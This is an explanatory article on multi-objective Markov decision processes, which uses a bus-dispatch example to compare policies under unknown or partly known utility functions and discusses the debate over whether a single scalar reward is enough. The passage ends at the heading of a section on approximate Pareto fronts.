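# Comparing policies when there are several objectives and the utility function is unknown or partly known

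## Why is there no single best policy when there are several objectives?

Multi-objective decision making is the study of how an agent should act when more than one thing matters. *Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Roijers and Whiteson, 2017) introduces the subject with the example of a doctor who wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. The managers of a reservoir want electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Most research on planning and on reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns how to behave from the rewards it receives) gives the agent a single number to maximize. This is convenient because a single number ranks everything the agent could do. Several numbers give no such ranking until someone decides how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, and often nobody has decided this, or only roughly. Even then, one can conclude a good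 deal about the best behaviour. Some difficulties remain after the user has completely settled the trade-off.

### One objective

The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Take a bus operator whose dispatching software decides, every few minutes, which vehicle to send out. An MDP describes the problem with six ingredients:

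- S, the set of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the buses are, how much charge their batteries hold, how many people are waiting.
- A, the set of actions, such as sending a diesel bus now or holding the departure until an electric one is free.
- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
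- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect to receive at once for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.
- μ, the probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T, that what happens next depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

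A policy, π, is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. The simplest policies name one action for each state. Others draw the action at random with fixed probabilities, and the most general ones also look back over the whole history of the run. One run of a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of that run is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Traffic is partly random, so the return differs from run to run. The value of a policy is its expected return. V(π, s) is the value when the run starts in state s, and V(π) is the average of these values over the starting states, weighted by μ.

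With one objective, a finite MDP always has a policy whose value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. This is not obvious, because one policy may have a higher value than another at dawn, when every battery is full, and a lower value in the evening rush. The best policy needs no randomness or memory and can assign one action to each state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, take this theorem as their starting point. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, add that policies that depend on the whole history do no better.

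The proof in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, makes it fairly clear where the guarantee comes from. Let V\*(s) be the highest value that any policy at all can reach from s. These numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Now take the policy that picks, in each state, an action that achieves the maximum. Its value is V\*(s) in every state. Memory cannot improve on this. For any policy, however much history it uses, and for any given starting state, some memoryless policy takes each action in each state with the same discounted frequency, and the value depends on nothing except those frequencies. Nor do the states compete with one another. If the agent does better from tomorrow's state, this can only raise the value of today's, so the agent can choose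 the best action in each state without spoiling any other.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. For example, if action number a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a, the next action is always better. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out that when the agent only partly observes the state, there is in general no stationary policy (one that depends only on the present) that is best from every state. With several objectives, the guarantee fails even in finite problems where the agent observes the full state.

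### Several objectives

A multi-objective MDP differs from an ordinary MDP only in that its reward R(s, a) is a vector, with one entry for each objective (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026, *It's a matter of timescale*). The return and the value **V**(π) are therefore vectors too.

Suppose the bus operator cares about punctuality and clean air, and has five policies to choose from. Their values are:

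| Policy | Punctuality | Clean air |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 5 |

Higher is better in both columns. Policy A might send the nearest bus, while policy C might wait for an electric one even if that delays passengers.

B beats E on both punctuality and clean air, so nobody who wants more of both would choose E. This relation is called Pareto dominance. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Five policies make ten pairs, and dominance ranks only this one. In each of the other nine, one policy is ahead on punctuality and the other on clean air, so the values alone do not tell us which to prefer. This cannot happen with a single objective, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Roijers and colleagues therefore describe the ordering of policies at a given state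 as complete with one objective and only partial with several.

The single-objective proof cannot simply be repeated for several objectives. RL Theory uses the term "ideal point", from multicriteria optimisation, for the point whose coordinates are each the best attainable value. In a single-objective MDP the coordinates are the states, and the theorem means that some policy reaches the ideal point. If the coordinates are the objectives instead, the operator's ideal point is (10, 10), and none of the five policies reaches it.

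The guarantee still holds for each objective taken alone. A is best for punctuality and C is best for clean air. But an action comes with its whole reward vector. Sending the diesel bus brings both the prompt departure and the exhaust, and the agent cannot take one action for the first objective and a different one, at the same moment, for the second. The Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, and there may be no maximum when the quantities being compared are vectors.

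Sometimes one policy is best on every objective. If the operator found a sixth policy with value (10, 10), it would be best whatever trade-off anyone preferred. Having two objectives is a problem only when they conflict, but in practice they usually do.

### What the user's utility adds

To choose a policy, the operator also needs to know how good each vector of results is for the user. A utility function u, which many papers call a scalarisation function, expresses this by turning each vector into one number. Given u, the operator can compare u(**V**(π)) across the five policies as if there were only one objective.

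Which policy is best depends on u, and each of the first four is best for some user. If utility is a weighted sum with weight 0.8 on punctuality and 0.2 on clean air, A scores 8.4 and the runner-up, B, scores 7. With equal weights, B leads with 7, against 6 for each of A, C and D. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, C leads with 9.2. D is best for an operator that loses its licence if clean air falls below 8 and otherwise cares mainly about punctuality, because the clean air requirement rules out A and B, and D is more punctual than C. This operator's utility function is not a weighted sum.

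E is best for nobody, provided that users want more of both objectives. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) treats this as the minimal assumption because it is part of what "objective" means. Costs also satisfy it once we negate them. Roijers and colleagues observe that without this assumption one could not discard any policy, since some utility function would favour even E.

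According to Mertens and colleagues, choosing a policy requires both a utility function and a criterion that determines whether to apply it to the average result, as in the bus calculations above, or to the result of each run before averaging. The two criteria are equivalent for weighted sums, but they can favour different policies for other utility functions.

How much we can conclude then depends on how much we know about u. The set of admissible utilities contains every utility function that our knowledge of the user does not rule out. This set shrinks as we learn more, and it is useful to distinguish three cases.

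At one extreme, we know only that more of each objective is better, so the utility function could be any increasing function. The operator can then rule out only E.

Between these extremes, we know something about the shape of u or about the trade-off. For example, Hayes and colleagues consider objectives that are amounts of goods to buy or sell on an open market. Utility will then typically be a weighted sum with the prices as weights, even if nobody knows the prices yet. Or suppose the bus operator is sure that utility is a weighted sum and that punctuality deserves at least half of the weight. The operator can then also rule out C and D. B is best while the weight on punctuality is between 0.5 and 0.625, and A is best above that. The operator still cannot name a single best policy, but only has to choose between these two.

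At the other extreme, we know u exactly, and it ranks all five policies from a given starting state, perhaps with ties. Even then, there may be no policy that is best from every state, although the single-objective theorem guarantees one. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example with a smooth, increasing utility function and only three states, one of them the end of the run.

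### What should count as a solution?

If there is no single best policy, it is unclear what an algorithm for these problems should produce. One tradition takes it as an axiom that the solution is the Pareto front, the set of all policies that no other policy dominates. For example, the target of *PA2D-MORL* (2026), a recent learning method, is the "Pareto policy set", which is defined by dominance between value vectors, without a utility function. For the bus operator, the solution under this axiom is A, B, C and D, regardless of what else the operator may know.

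Roijers and colleagues argue for working in the other direction, which they call the utility-based approach. They reason that somebody will eventually run one policy, and that choosing it means collapsing its value vector into a single utility, even if only implicitly in the user's head. A solution therefore needs only a best policy for each utility function the user might have. A set that contains these is called a coverage set, and its form should be derived from the facts of the case. If the operator knows that punctuality deserves at least half the weight in a weighted sum, the solution is A and B, and computing C and D wastes time.

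Hayes and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The designer first collects whatever information there is about the user's utility and decides which kinds of policy are acceptable. For example, randomized policies can do strictly better than deterministic ones when there are several objectives, but patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. The designer then uses the utility information and the acceptable kinds of policy to define what counts as a solution. It makes sense to pick an algorithm only after this step, along with a way for the user to choose among the policies if the solution contains several.

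An advantage of the axiomatic approach, which Hayes and colleagues acknowledge, is that the Pareto front contains a best policy for any increasing utility function that has one, so nobody has to consider what those functions look like. If we can't establish anything about the user, the utility-based approach also leads to the Pareto front, at least when utility applies to average results. The disagreement is therefore about cases where we know more, which seem to be common in practice. The front is typically large and can require too much computation to find, and some of its policies may be nearly worthless to the user.

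The Pareto front can also leave out policies that a user would prefer, which is perhaps the more serious objection to adopting it by axiom. This can happen when utility applies to each run separately. For example, a patient who will undergo a treatment once may reasonably prefer a policy with slightly worse averages and much less risk of a terrible outcome, and that policy can lie outside the Pareto front of average results. Rodriguez-Soto notes that the set of policies to consider in this setting contains the Pareto front and may include other policies.

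The choice of method also affects who decides what to optimise. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning fits the same scheme, with one objective and a utility function that returns the reward total unchanged. There, the system's developer decides what to optimise. If an algorithm instead produces a policy for each of several possible utility functions, the user, who will have to live with the results, can make the final decision.

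The utility-based approach makes the substantial assumption that a utility function exists, whether or not it is known. Rodriguez-Soto describes a well-established line of work that does not assume this, for example by putting safety strictly first and using performance only to break ties. In general, no utility function can represent such a strict priority.

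## Why not combine the objectives into one reward at the start?

The bus operator could decide today that a point of punctuality is worth two points of clean air, add the two up on that basis, and give the dispatching software a single reward to maximize. Roijers and colleagues split such a plan into two steps. First, the operator chooses a utility function. Then someone has to build an ordinary MDP, with a single reward, in which the expected return of every policy equals the utility of its value vector from every starting state. The second step can fail even when everyone agrees on the utility function.

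### Where the plan breaks down

Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios in which one of these steps is impossible, impractical or unwise.

Suppose a city wants its public transport to be fast and to pollute little, and both objectives can be converted into money. Economists can estimate what an hour of lost working time costs, and the city has to buy credits for its pollution. Utility is then a weighted sum, but the credits trade on an open market and nobody knows next month's price. The city could make a new plan whenever the price changes, but this may take too long for a complex network. It can instead compute a coverage set for all possible prices in advance, and pick a plan from it once the price is known. This takes more computation than making a single plan, but the city does it only once and can do it when computers are idle. If the city could replan overnight, it would have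 little need for the set.

In the next scenario, nobody can state the weights. A new rail line would make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. The planners may be unable to put a number on the view, and if a committee decides, its members may disagree. They could still estimate a number, for example from how far house prices fall in the streets that lose the view. Roijers and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but they object that setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. Decision analysts usually present the alternatives before asking for preferences for the same reason. An algorithm can help by discarding the plans that no weights would favour and showing the committee the rest.

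In the last scenario, the user's utility function is known exactly but is not a weighted sum. The operator has finished choosing, and the difficulty is building the single-reward MDP.

### Why a weighted sum passes through

If utility is a weighted sum with weights **w**, it makes no difference whether we weight the rewards before or after adding them up and averaging over runs:

**w** · E[**r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + …] = E[**w**·**r**₀ + γ(**w**·**r**₁) + γ²(**w**·**r**₂) + …]

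The left side is the utility of the policy's value vector, and the right side is the expected return in an ordinary MDP whose reward at each step is **w**·**r**. The operator can therefore replace every reward vector with its weighted sum and use standard single-objective methods.

Other utility functions do not pass through the sum in this way. Roijers and colleagues show this with the Tchebycheff function, which measures how far a result falls short of an optimistic reference point **p**:

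u(**V**) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ| − ε Σᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|

The first term is the largest weighted shortfall on any objective. The second is a small correction, where ε is a tiny positive number. It ensures that progress on any objective raises the score as long as the result is below the reference point.

Let the reference point be (3, 3), the weights 0.5 each and ε = 0.01, without discounting. An agent receives the reward (0, 3) and then (3, 0). Its total is (3, 3), which equals the reference point and so scores 0. If we score each reward separately instead, (0, 3) scores −1.5 − 0.01 × 1.5 = −1.515, because it falls short by 3 on one objective, a weighted shortfall of 1.5. The reward (3, 0) scores the same, so the two scores add up to −3.03.

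This would do no harm if every policy's score were off by the same amount. But the ranking can change too, as a second policy that earns (1, 1) twice makes clear:

| Rewards received | Total | Utility of the total | Sum of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), then (3, 0) | (3, 3) | 0 | −3.03 |
| (1, 1), then (1, 1) | (2, 2) | −0.51 | −2.04 |

An agent that maximizes the separate scores will choose the second policy, although the first gives more of both objectives. Maximizing the utility function itself would never lead to this choice.

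How much a reward adds to utility depends on the rewards the agent has already received. At the start of the run, (3, 0) raises utility by only 0.015, from −1.53 to −1.515. After (0, 3), the same reward raises it by 1.515. A reward function that depends only on the present state and action cannot reflect this difference, and the Bellman equation assumes that rewards add up. Including the accrued reward in the state can restore additivity, but may make the problem too large to solve.

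Scoring each step separately is sometimes right. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises nonlinearly with the force of an impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one hard crash. The designer should therefore apply the nonlinear function at each step and can then add up the results. The Tchebycheff calculation goes wrong because the user in that example cares about the total.

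### Is one reward enough?

Some researchers nevertheless think that a single reward is always adequate. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one number that the agent receives at each step. Roijers and colleagues point out that problems with several objectives can still exist under this hypothesis, but that it implies one can always turn them into problems with a single, additive reward.

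Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made a related, bolder proposal in *Reward is enough* that one can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximize reward. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases. In their view, a single reward can already represent weighted combinations of objectives, and even a taste for or an aversion to risk, so a method that solves the general problem of maximizing one cumulative reward will also solve the special cases.

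*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes this. Some readers of the draft thought it attacked a straw man, because Silver and colleagues' wording of the hypothesis does not mention scalars (single numbers). *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* replies that *Reward is enough* defines reward as a scalar elsewhere.

The main technical reason not to combine the objectives at the start is that a weighted sum cannot represent every utility function. For example, D is best for the bus operator that loses its licence when clean air falls below 8. But under a weighted sum, D beats B only if the weight on punctuality is below 0.25, and beats C only if that weight is above 0.5, so no weighted sum puts D first.

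Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with vector rewards can adapt faster when the user's priorities change. While it pursues the current trade-off, it can keep learning about every objective, including those that currently count for little, so it already has much of what it needs for a new trade-off. An agent that has only received the combined reward has no record of the separate rewards. Faster adaptation seems to be an advantage of vector rewards whether or not Sutton's hypothesis is true, because it applies to weighted sums too.

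They reply to the charge that multi-objective problems are a special case by arguing that single-reward problems are the special case, because a single reward is a vector of length one. This is true, but it does not settle much by itself, because the dispute is over Silver and colleagues' claim that every vector problem has an equivalent with one reward.

The evidence from biology is weaker still. Animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and these work on different timescales, since an animal must respond to pain at once while it can go hours or days without food. But Vamplew and colleagues themselves say that evolution, which produced these animals, has a single objective, reproductive fitness. A process with one objective can therefore produce animals with several drives.

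### The axioms behind a single reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what a user's preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some moment on, the user always weakly prefers the distribution of histories the first has produced so far to that produced by the second.

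Four of their axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. For any distributions A, B and C:

- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble, at the same odds, between B and C.
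- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function over histories. This utility function gives a kind of reward, since each step can be rewarded by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the entire history. The hypothesis is more interesting for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

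For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two continuations of a run and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiplies the difference in how good they are by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends on t and not on the continuations. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that

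u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and history h, and expected utility ranks the distributions. The authors have also formalized this theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The discount may vary from step to step, whereas the MDPs in most of the multi-objective literature have a constant one.

If utility applies to each run, the Tchebycheff user satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. On their own, the rewards (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good for this user. After a first reward of (2, 0), the totals are (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the user prefers (2, 1) by 0.5, which cannot be obtained by multiplying the original difference of zero by any factor.

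Other multi-objective goals violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained problems, in which the agent maximizes one expected reward while keeping another above a threshold. The bus operator's licence imposes such a constraint if it depends on expected clean air. The operator prefers D, with value (4, 8), to B, with value (7, 7), because B provides too little clean air. Now suppose the operator tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between D and C, where C has value (2, 10). This mixture has value (3, 9). The same coin toss between B and C has value (4.5, 8.5). Both mixtures satisfy the licence and the second is more punctual, so the operator prefers the mixture with B.

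Whether independence is a reasonable demand seems to depend on the user's situation. If the operator tosses the coin once, gets B and runs B all year, it will lose its licence, even though its expected clean air score was 8.5. This suggests that the axiom is right and that the operator should attach utility to the actual outcome. But if the authority measures the average over hundreds of depots, each of which tosses its own coin, then the average is the actual outcome and the operator's preference is sensible.

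According to Bowling and colleagues, vector rewards can express more than scalar rewards only by violating at least one axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a more cautious lesson from the same theorem, that anyone who writes down a reward function should know which goals the axioms exclude. Completeness, for example, requires that a person can compare any two options. The committee that cannot weigh a view against a faster train may violate this axiom. A strict priority for one objective generally violates continuity.

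### What a Markov reward cannot express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a multi-objective task as a complete ranking of all stationary policies, based only on each policy's value vector. They conclude that, if the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount stay the same, a single Markov reward can give this ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. The weights can be negative.

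The proof uses the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's expected return under any Markov reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. If the single reward reproduces the ranking, two policies with equal values on every objective must also tie under it. The attainable frequencies fill out a solid region, so this can happen only if the value under the single reward is a weighted combination of the values on the objectives. Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If the members of a group and the group itself all maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

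Therefore, outside degenerate cases, no Markov reward reproduces the ranking of a user who judges a policy by its worst objective, or who counts how many objectives reach a threshold. The same is true of the licence rule, except when the constraint doesn't affect the ranking, for example because every policy satisfies it, or when both objectives rank the policies identically.

The demand for a complete ranking matters because it is much easier to write a reward that only has to make the right policy come out best. Skalse and Abate show that this can be done for any policy that assigns one action to each state. The reward is 0 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. If D is such a policy, the bus operator could make it the unique best policy in this way. But the operator would have to know D already to write the reward, so the reward would not help it find D. Skalse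 and Abate also argue for ranking all policies because the agent will probably never find the best one in a complex problem, so the reward should rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

The other important assumption is that the states stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove a companion result about risk for a single reward with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If a second Markov reward ranks all conceivable runs in the same order as the first, its returns can differ from the first's only by a positive factor and a constant. A designer therefore cannot produce risk aversion by choosing a Markov reward whose return is a concave function of the original return. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state records the whole history. They put little weight on this exception because the designer would need to know the environment in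 detail, and the resulting reward would stop working in a different one.

An earlier presentation of this argument is titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The title is fair if the hypothesis means that a Markov reward on the given states can express every such ranking. It does not conflict with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, because their axioms rule out these rankings or their framework allows a richer description of the state.

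*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to 17 formalisms for specifying a task. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. One of the 17 corresponds to applying the utility function to each run's return, and another to applying it to the average return.

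When utility applies to each run, several rewards are no more expressive than one. A designer can choose a single reward and discount so that every possible run has a different return, then use a nonlinear function to assign each return the desired utility for that run. The added expressive power comes from the nonlinear function. The result has limited practical significance because this function can be extremely irregular and need not increase with the reward.

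Applying utility to averages is strictly more expressive than applying it to individual runs. For example, a user may want a certain run to happen with probability at least 0.5 and not care about any further increase. No utility function over individual runs can capture this, because if the run raises expected utility at all, making it more likely raises expected utility further. But applying utility to averages may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive power, which means 500 rewards for 10 states and 5 actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, and leave open how best to trade expressive power against ease of optimization.

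Another response is to keep the weighted sum but add more terms to it. Mertens and colleagues see this tendency in work on successor features, a technique for reusing what an agent has learned when its reward changes. The technique treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, a weighted sum can represent any reward that depends only on the state. One can also add a nonlinear function of the current rewards as a feature. But the technique still takes only weighted sums of the features accumulated over time, so in general it cannot handle a utility that is nonlinear in the total or the average.

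### What remains is mostly practical

These theorems are consistent with each other. They appear to disagree because they use different definitions of a task and different rules about whether the designer may enlarge the state. They do not establish whether a user who violates independence is making a mistake, which is a question about rationality.

An operator usually loses very little by combining the objectives at the start if it knows the weights, is sure that utility is a weighted sum, and expects neither to change. The case for keeping the objectives separate is strongest when one of these conditions fails, and the most common failure is probably that the operator doesn't know the weights.

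Separating rewards from utility can help even when there is only one objective. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that can carry on as usual or send most of its workers on a risky exploratory dig. If the dig fails, the company breaks its delivery contracts, pays a penalty p and suffers harm h to its reputation. The reward is the amount mined. If each unit sells for d, utility is d times the total amount mined, minus p + h if the company breaks the contracts.

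The managers may have little idea how large h is. If the designer builds a guess into the reward, the agent learns one policy that depends on the guess, and nobody sees what a different guess would have led to. The designer can instead have the agent learn a best policy for each of many values of h and show the managers the results. This need not take many times as much training, because a single neural network can take h as an input, and experience gathered under one value can improve its policies for the others. If the managers later change their minds about h, they can switch to another policy without retraining the agent.

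## What follows if all we know is that more of each objective is better?

Suppose the bus operator can tell us only that it wants more punctuality and cleaner air. Its utility function could be any strictly increasing function, meaning one that gives a higher number whenever some objective goes up and none goes down. This section assumes that utility applies to average results. If it applies to each run, we need a notion of dominance between whole distributions of returns.

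### Dominance is unanimity

Write **x** ≻ **y** when **x** dominates **y**, which means that xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every objective i and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one. Dominance then amounts to unanimity among all the users the operator might turn out to be:

**x** ≻ **y** if and only if u(**x**) > u(**y**) for every strictly increasing u.

The "only if" half is just the definition of strictly increasing. For the other half, suppose that **x** does not dominate **y**. If the two vectors are equal, every utility function ties them and none ranks **x** higher. Otherwise **x** is lower than **y** on some objective i. Take a weighted sum that puts a small weight δ on each of the other n − 1 objectives and all the remaining weight on i. The difference between the two utilities is

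**w**·**x** − **w**·**y** = −(1 − (n − 1)δ)(yᵢ − xᵢ) + δ Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other objectives. As δ shrinks, the second term vanishes and the first approaches −(yᵢ − xᵢ), which is negative. So for some small positive δ, this user prefers **y**.

For example, B scores 5 points higher than A on clean air but 3 points lower on punctuality. A user who puts 0.9 of the weight on punctuality scores A at 9.2 and B at 7, so not every user prefers B. The weight δ must be positive because a user who gives an objective no weight does not want more of it.

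The dissenting user's utility function in this proof is always a weighted sum. So learning that the utility function is a weighted sum with positive but unknown weights doesn't let the operator rank any more pairs of policies, even though it rules out almost all increasing functions.

### The front and the coverage set

Let Π be the set of available policies and 𝒰 the set of admissible utilities. Following Roijers and colleagues, we can define three sets of policies:

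- The undominated set contains each policy π for which there is a u in 𝒰 such that u(**V**(π)) ≥ u(**V**(π′)) for all π′ in Π.
- The Pareto front contains each policy π for which there is no π′ in Π with **V**(π′) ≻ **V**(π).
- A coverage set is a subset of the undominated set that contains, for every u in 𝒰, some π with u(**V**(π)) ≥ u(**V**(π′)) for all π′ in Π.

If 𝒰 contains all strictly increasing functions, the two definitions give the same set: the policies that are best under some u in 𝒰 are exactly those that no other policy dominates. A policy outside the front is never best, because a policy that dominates it does better under every u. For any policy π on the front, we can construct a u under which π is best. We start with any strictly increasing function whose values lie between 0 and 1, and add a bonus of 1 at every vector that is at least as high as **V**(π) on every objective.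 The new function is still strictly increasing, since improving a vector never removes its bonus. Only π and policies with the same value get the bonus, so π is best.

For D, this construction gives a user who needs at least 4 on punctuality and 8 on clean air. That user resembles the operator with the licence, so the construction is less contrived than it may look. Roijers and colleagues also report that Tchebycheff functions alone, with varying weights, are enough to make every policy on the front best for some user.

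This is why the bus operator could rule out only E, as long as it has to pick one of the five outright.

There can be more than one coverage set. Suppose a policy B′ uses different routes from B but also has value (7, 7). The undominated set contains both, while a coverage set needs only one of them. If 𝒰 is smaller, policies with different values can also replace each other. For example, if the operator knows that utility is a weighted sum with exactly 0.625 of the weight on punctuality, A and B both score 7, so either one alone is a coverage set.

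Coverage sets depend on μ, the distribution over starting states, unlike the best policy for a single objective. For example, a policy may belong in the set only if most days start with full batteries.

Some users do not value every improvement. An operator might care only whether clean air reaches 5, in which case E ties for best with B, C and D. If we allow utility functions that never fall when an objective rises but may stay level, E is back in the undominated set. We can still leave E out of the coverage set, because B is at least as good as E for these users too.

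If we drop the assumption that more is better, we can't rule out even E, because u(**x**) = −|x₁ − 6| − |x₂ − 5| gives it a score of 0 and every other policy a negative score. We can write such a function for any policy, so the operator would have to work out the value of every policy before choosing. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are over a million deterministic policies that ignore the past, and many more if policies can use memory.

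### More objectives, fewer comparisons

Dominance ranks fewer pairs of policies as the number of objectives grows. Suppose two policies are scored on n objectives, all the scores are independent, and the two scores on each objective come from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each policy has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being ahead on all n objectives, so dominance ranks the pair with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

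We can also calculate how many policies survive. Let M(n, N) be the expected number that no other policy dominates, out of N random policies with n objectives. Sort the policies by one objective, best first. Only the k − 1 policies ahead of it can dominate the policy in place k, and they do so if they dominate it on the other n − 1 objectives. By symmetry, it survives with probability M(n − 1, k)/k. Hence

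M(n, N) = M(n − 1, 1)/1 + M(n − 1, 2)/2 + … + M(n − 1, N)/N,

with M(1, k) = 1. For 1,000 policies this gives:

| Objectives | Chance that dominance ranks a pair | Expected survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 29 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 157 |
| 10 | about 0.2% | 765 |

So for random policies, knowing that more of each objective is better rules out most of them when there are two objectives, but less than a quarter when there are ten. Some decisions involve even more objectives. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis that lists about seventeen for the purchase of a single tank. With seventeen objectives, the chance of being able to rank a random pair of policies is 1 in 65,536.

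Real objectives are rarely independent. Dominance ranks more pairs of policies when the objectives tend to rise together, and fewer when they conflict. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) measures this on artificial optimisation problems with 2 to 20 objectives. In these problems too, the share of solutions that no other solution dominates grows with the number of objectives, and correlations between the objectives change that share.

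### How large the front can be

It is easy to find one policy on the front. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) explains that one can choose any positive weights and solve the resulting single-reward MDP. The solution must be on the front, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Finding the whole front is much harder. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) calls the large number of undominated policies the main difficulty of the multi-objective setting.

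*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) gives an example that shows how large the front can get. An agent passes through N states in a row and then stops. In each state it chooses which of two objectives receives a reward, and the reward doubles at every step (1, 2, 4 and so on). Every whole number from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1 is a sum of different powers of two in exactly one way, so the deterministic policies produce 2ᴺ different values, all of the form (x, 2ᴺ − 1 − x). More of one objective always means less of the other, so all of these values are on the front. With N = 20, or 21 states counting the final one, the front contains 1,048,576 values.

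Even checking whether a target can be achieved can be hard. Chatterjee and colleagues use the same kind of chain, with arbitrary whole numbers a₁, …, a_N as rewards, and ask whether some deterministic policy gives at least p on the first objective and at least the total of the numbers minus p on the second. Such a policy exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to p. Deciding whether they do is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves it in polynomial time.

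If policies may choose actions at random, linear programming answers the question in polynomial time, although the front then usually has infinitely many points. In another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent's first action decides which of two objectives it earns reward for during the rest of the run. Choosing the first objective with probability x gives a different undominated value for every x between 0 and 1.

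This infinite front has a finite description. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the attainable values form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the values of deterministic policies. The front lies on its surface. The policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in just one state, so the algorithm finds a first corner by solving a single-objective problem, then moves from corner to corner by changing the action in one state at a time. It takes as many rounds as the front has corners, which can still be a very large number.

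It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, described the front as typically exponential in size. Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, says that for most problems the front grows only moderately in applications, although almost every kind of problem has exponential worst cases.

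The doubling chain suggests why both could be right. With 21 states, its last reward has to be 524,288 times its first. If the rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 10, twenty steps could produce only 201 different totals on the first objective. The front would then have at most 201 values, because only the best second total for each first total can be on it.

Röglin's explanation is that small random changes to the numbers in a problem usually destroy the worst cases. Brunsch and Röglin (2011), in *Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization*, consider problems with n yes-or-no decisions and d + 1 objectives, of which d are linear in the decisions. After random perturbation, the expected size of the front is at most of order n²ᵈφᵈ, where φ is larger when the perturbation is smaller. For two objectives, this is n²φ. The chain fits this setting, but MDPs in general do not, because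 an early action can change which later decisions matter. The result is therefore encouraging for sequential problems, but it doesn't establish how large their fronts are.

### Approximate fronts

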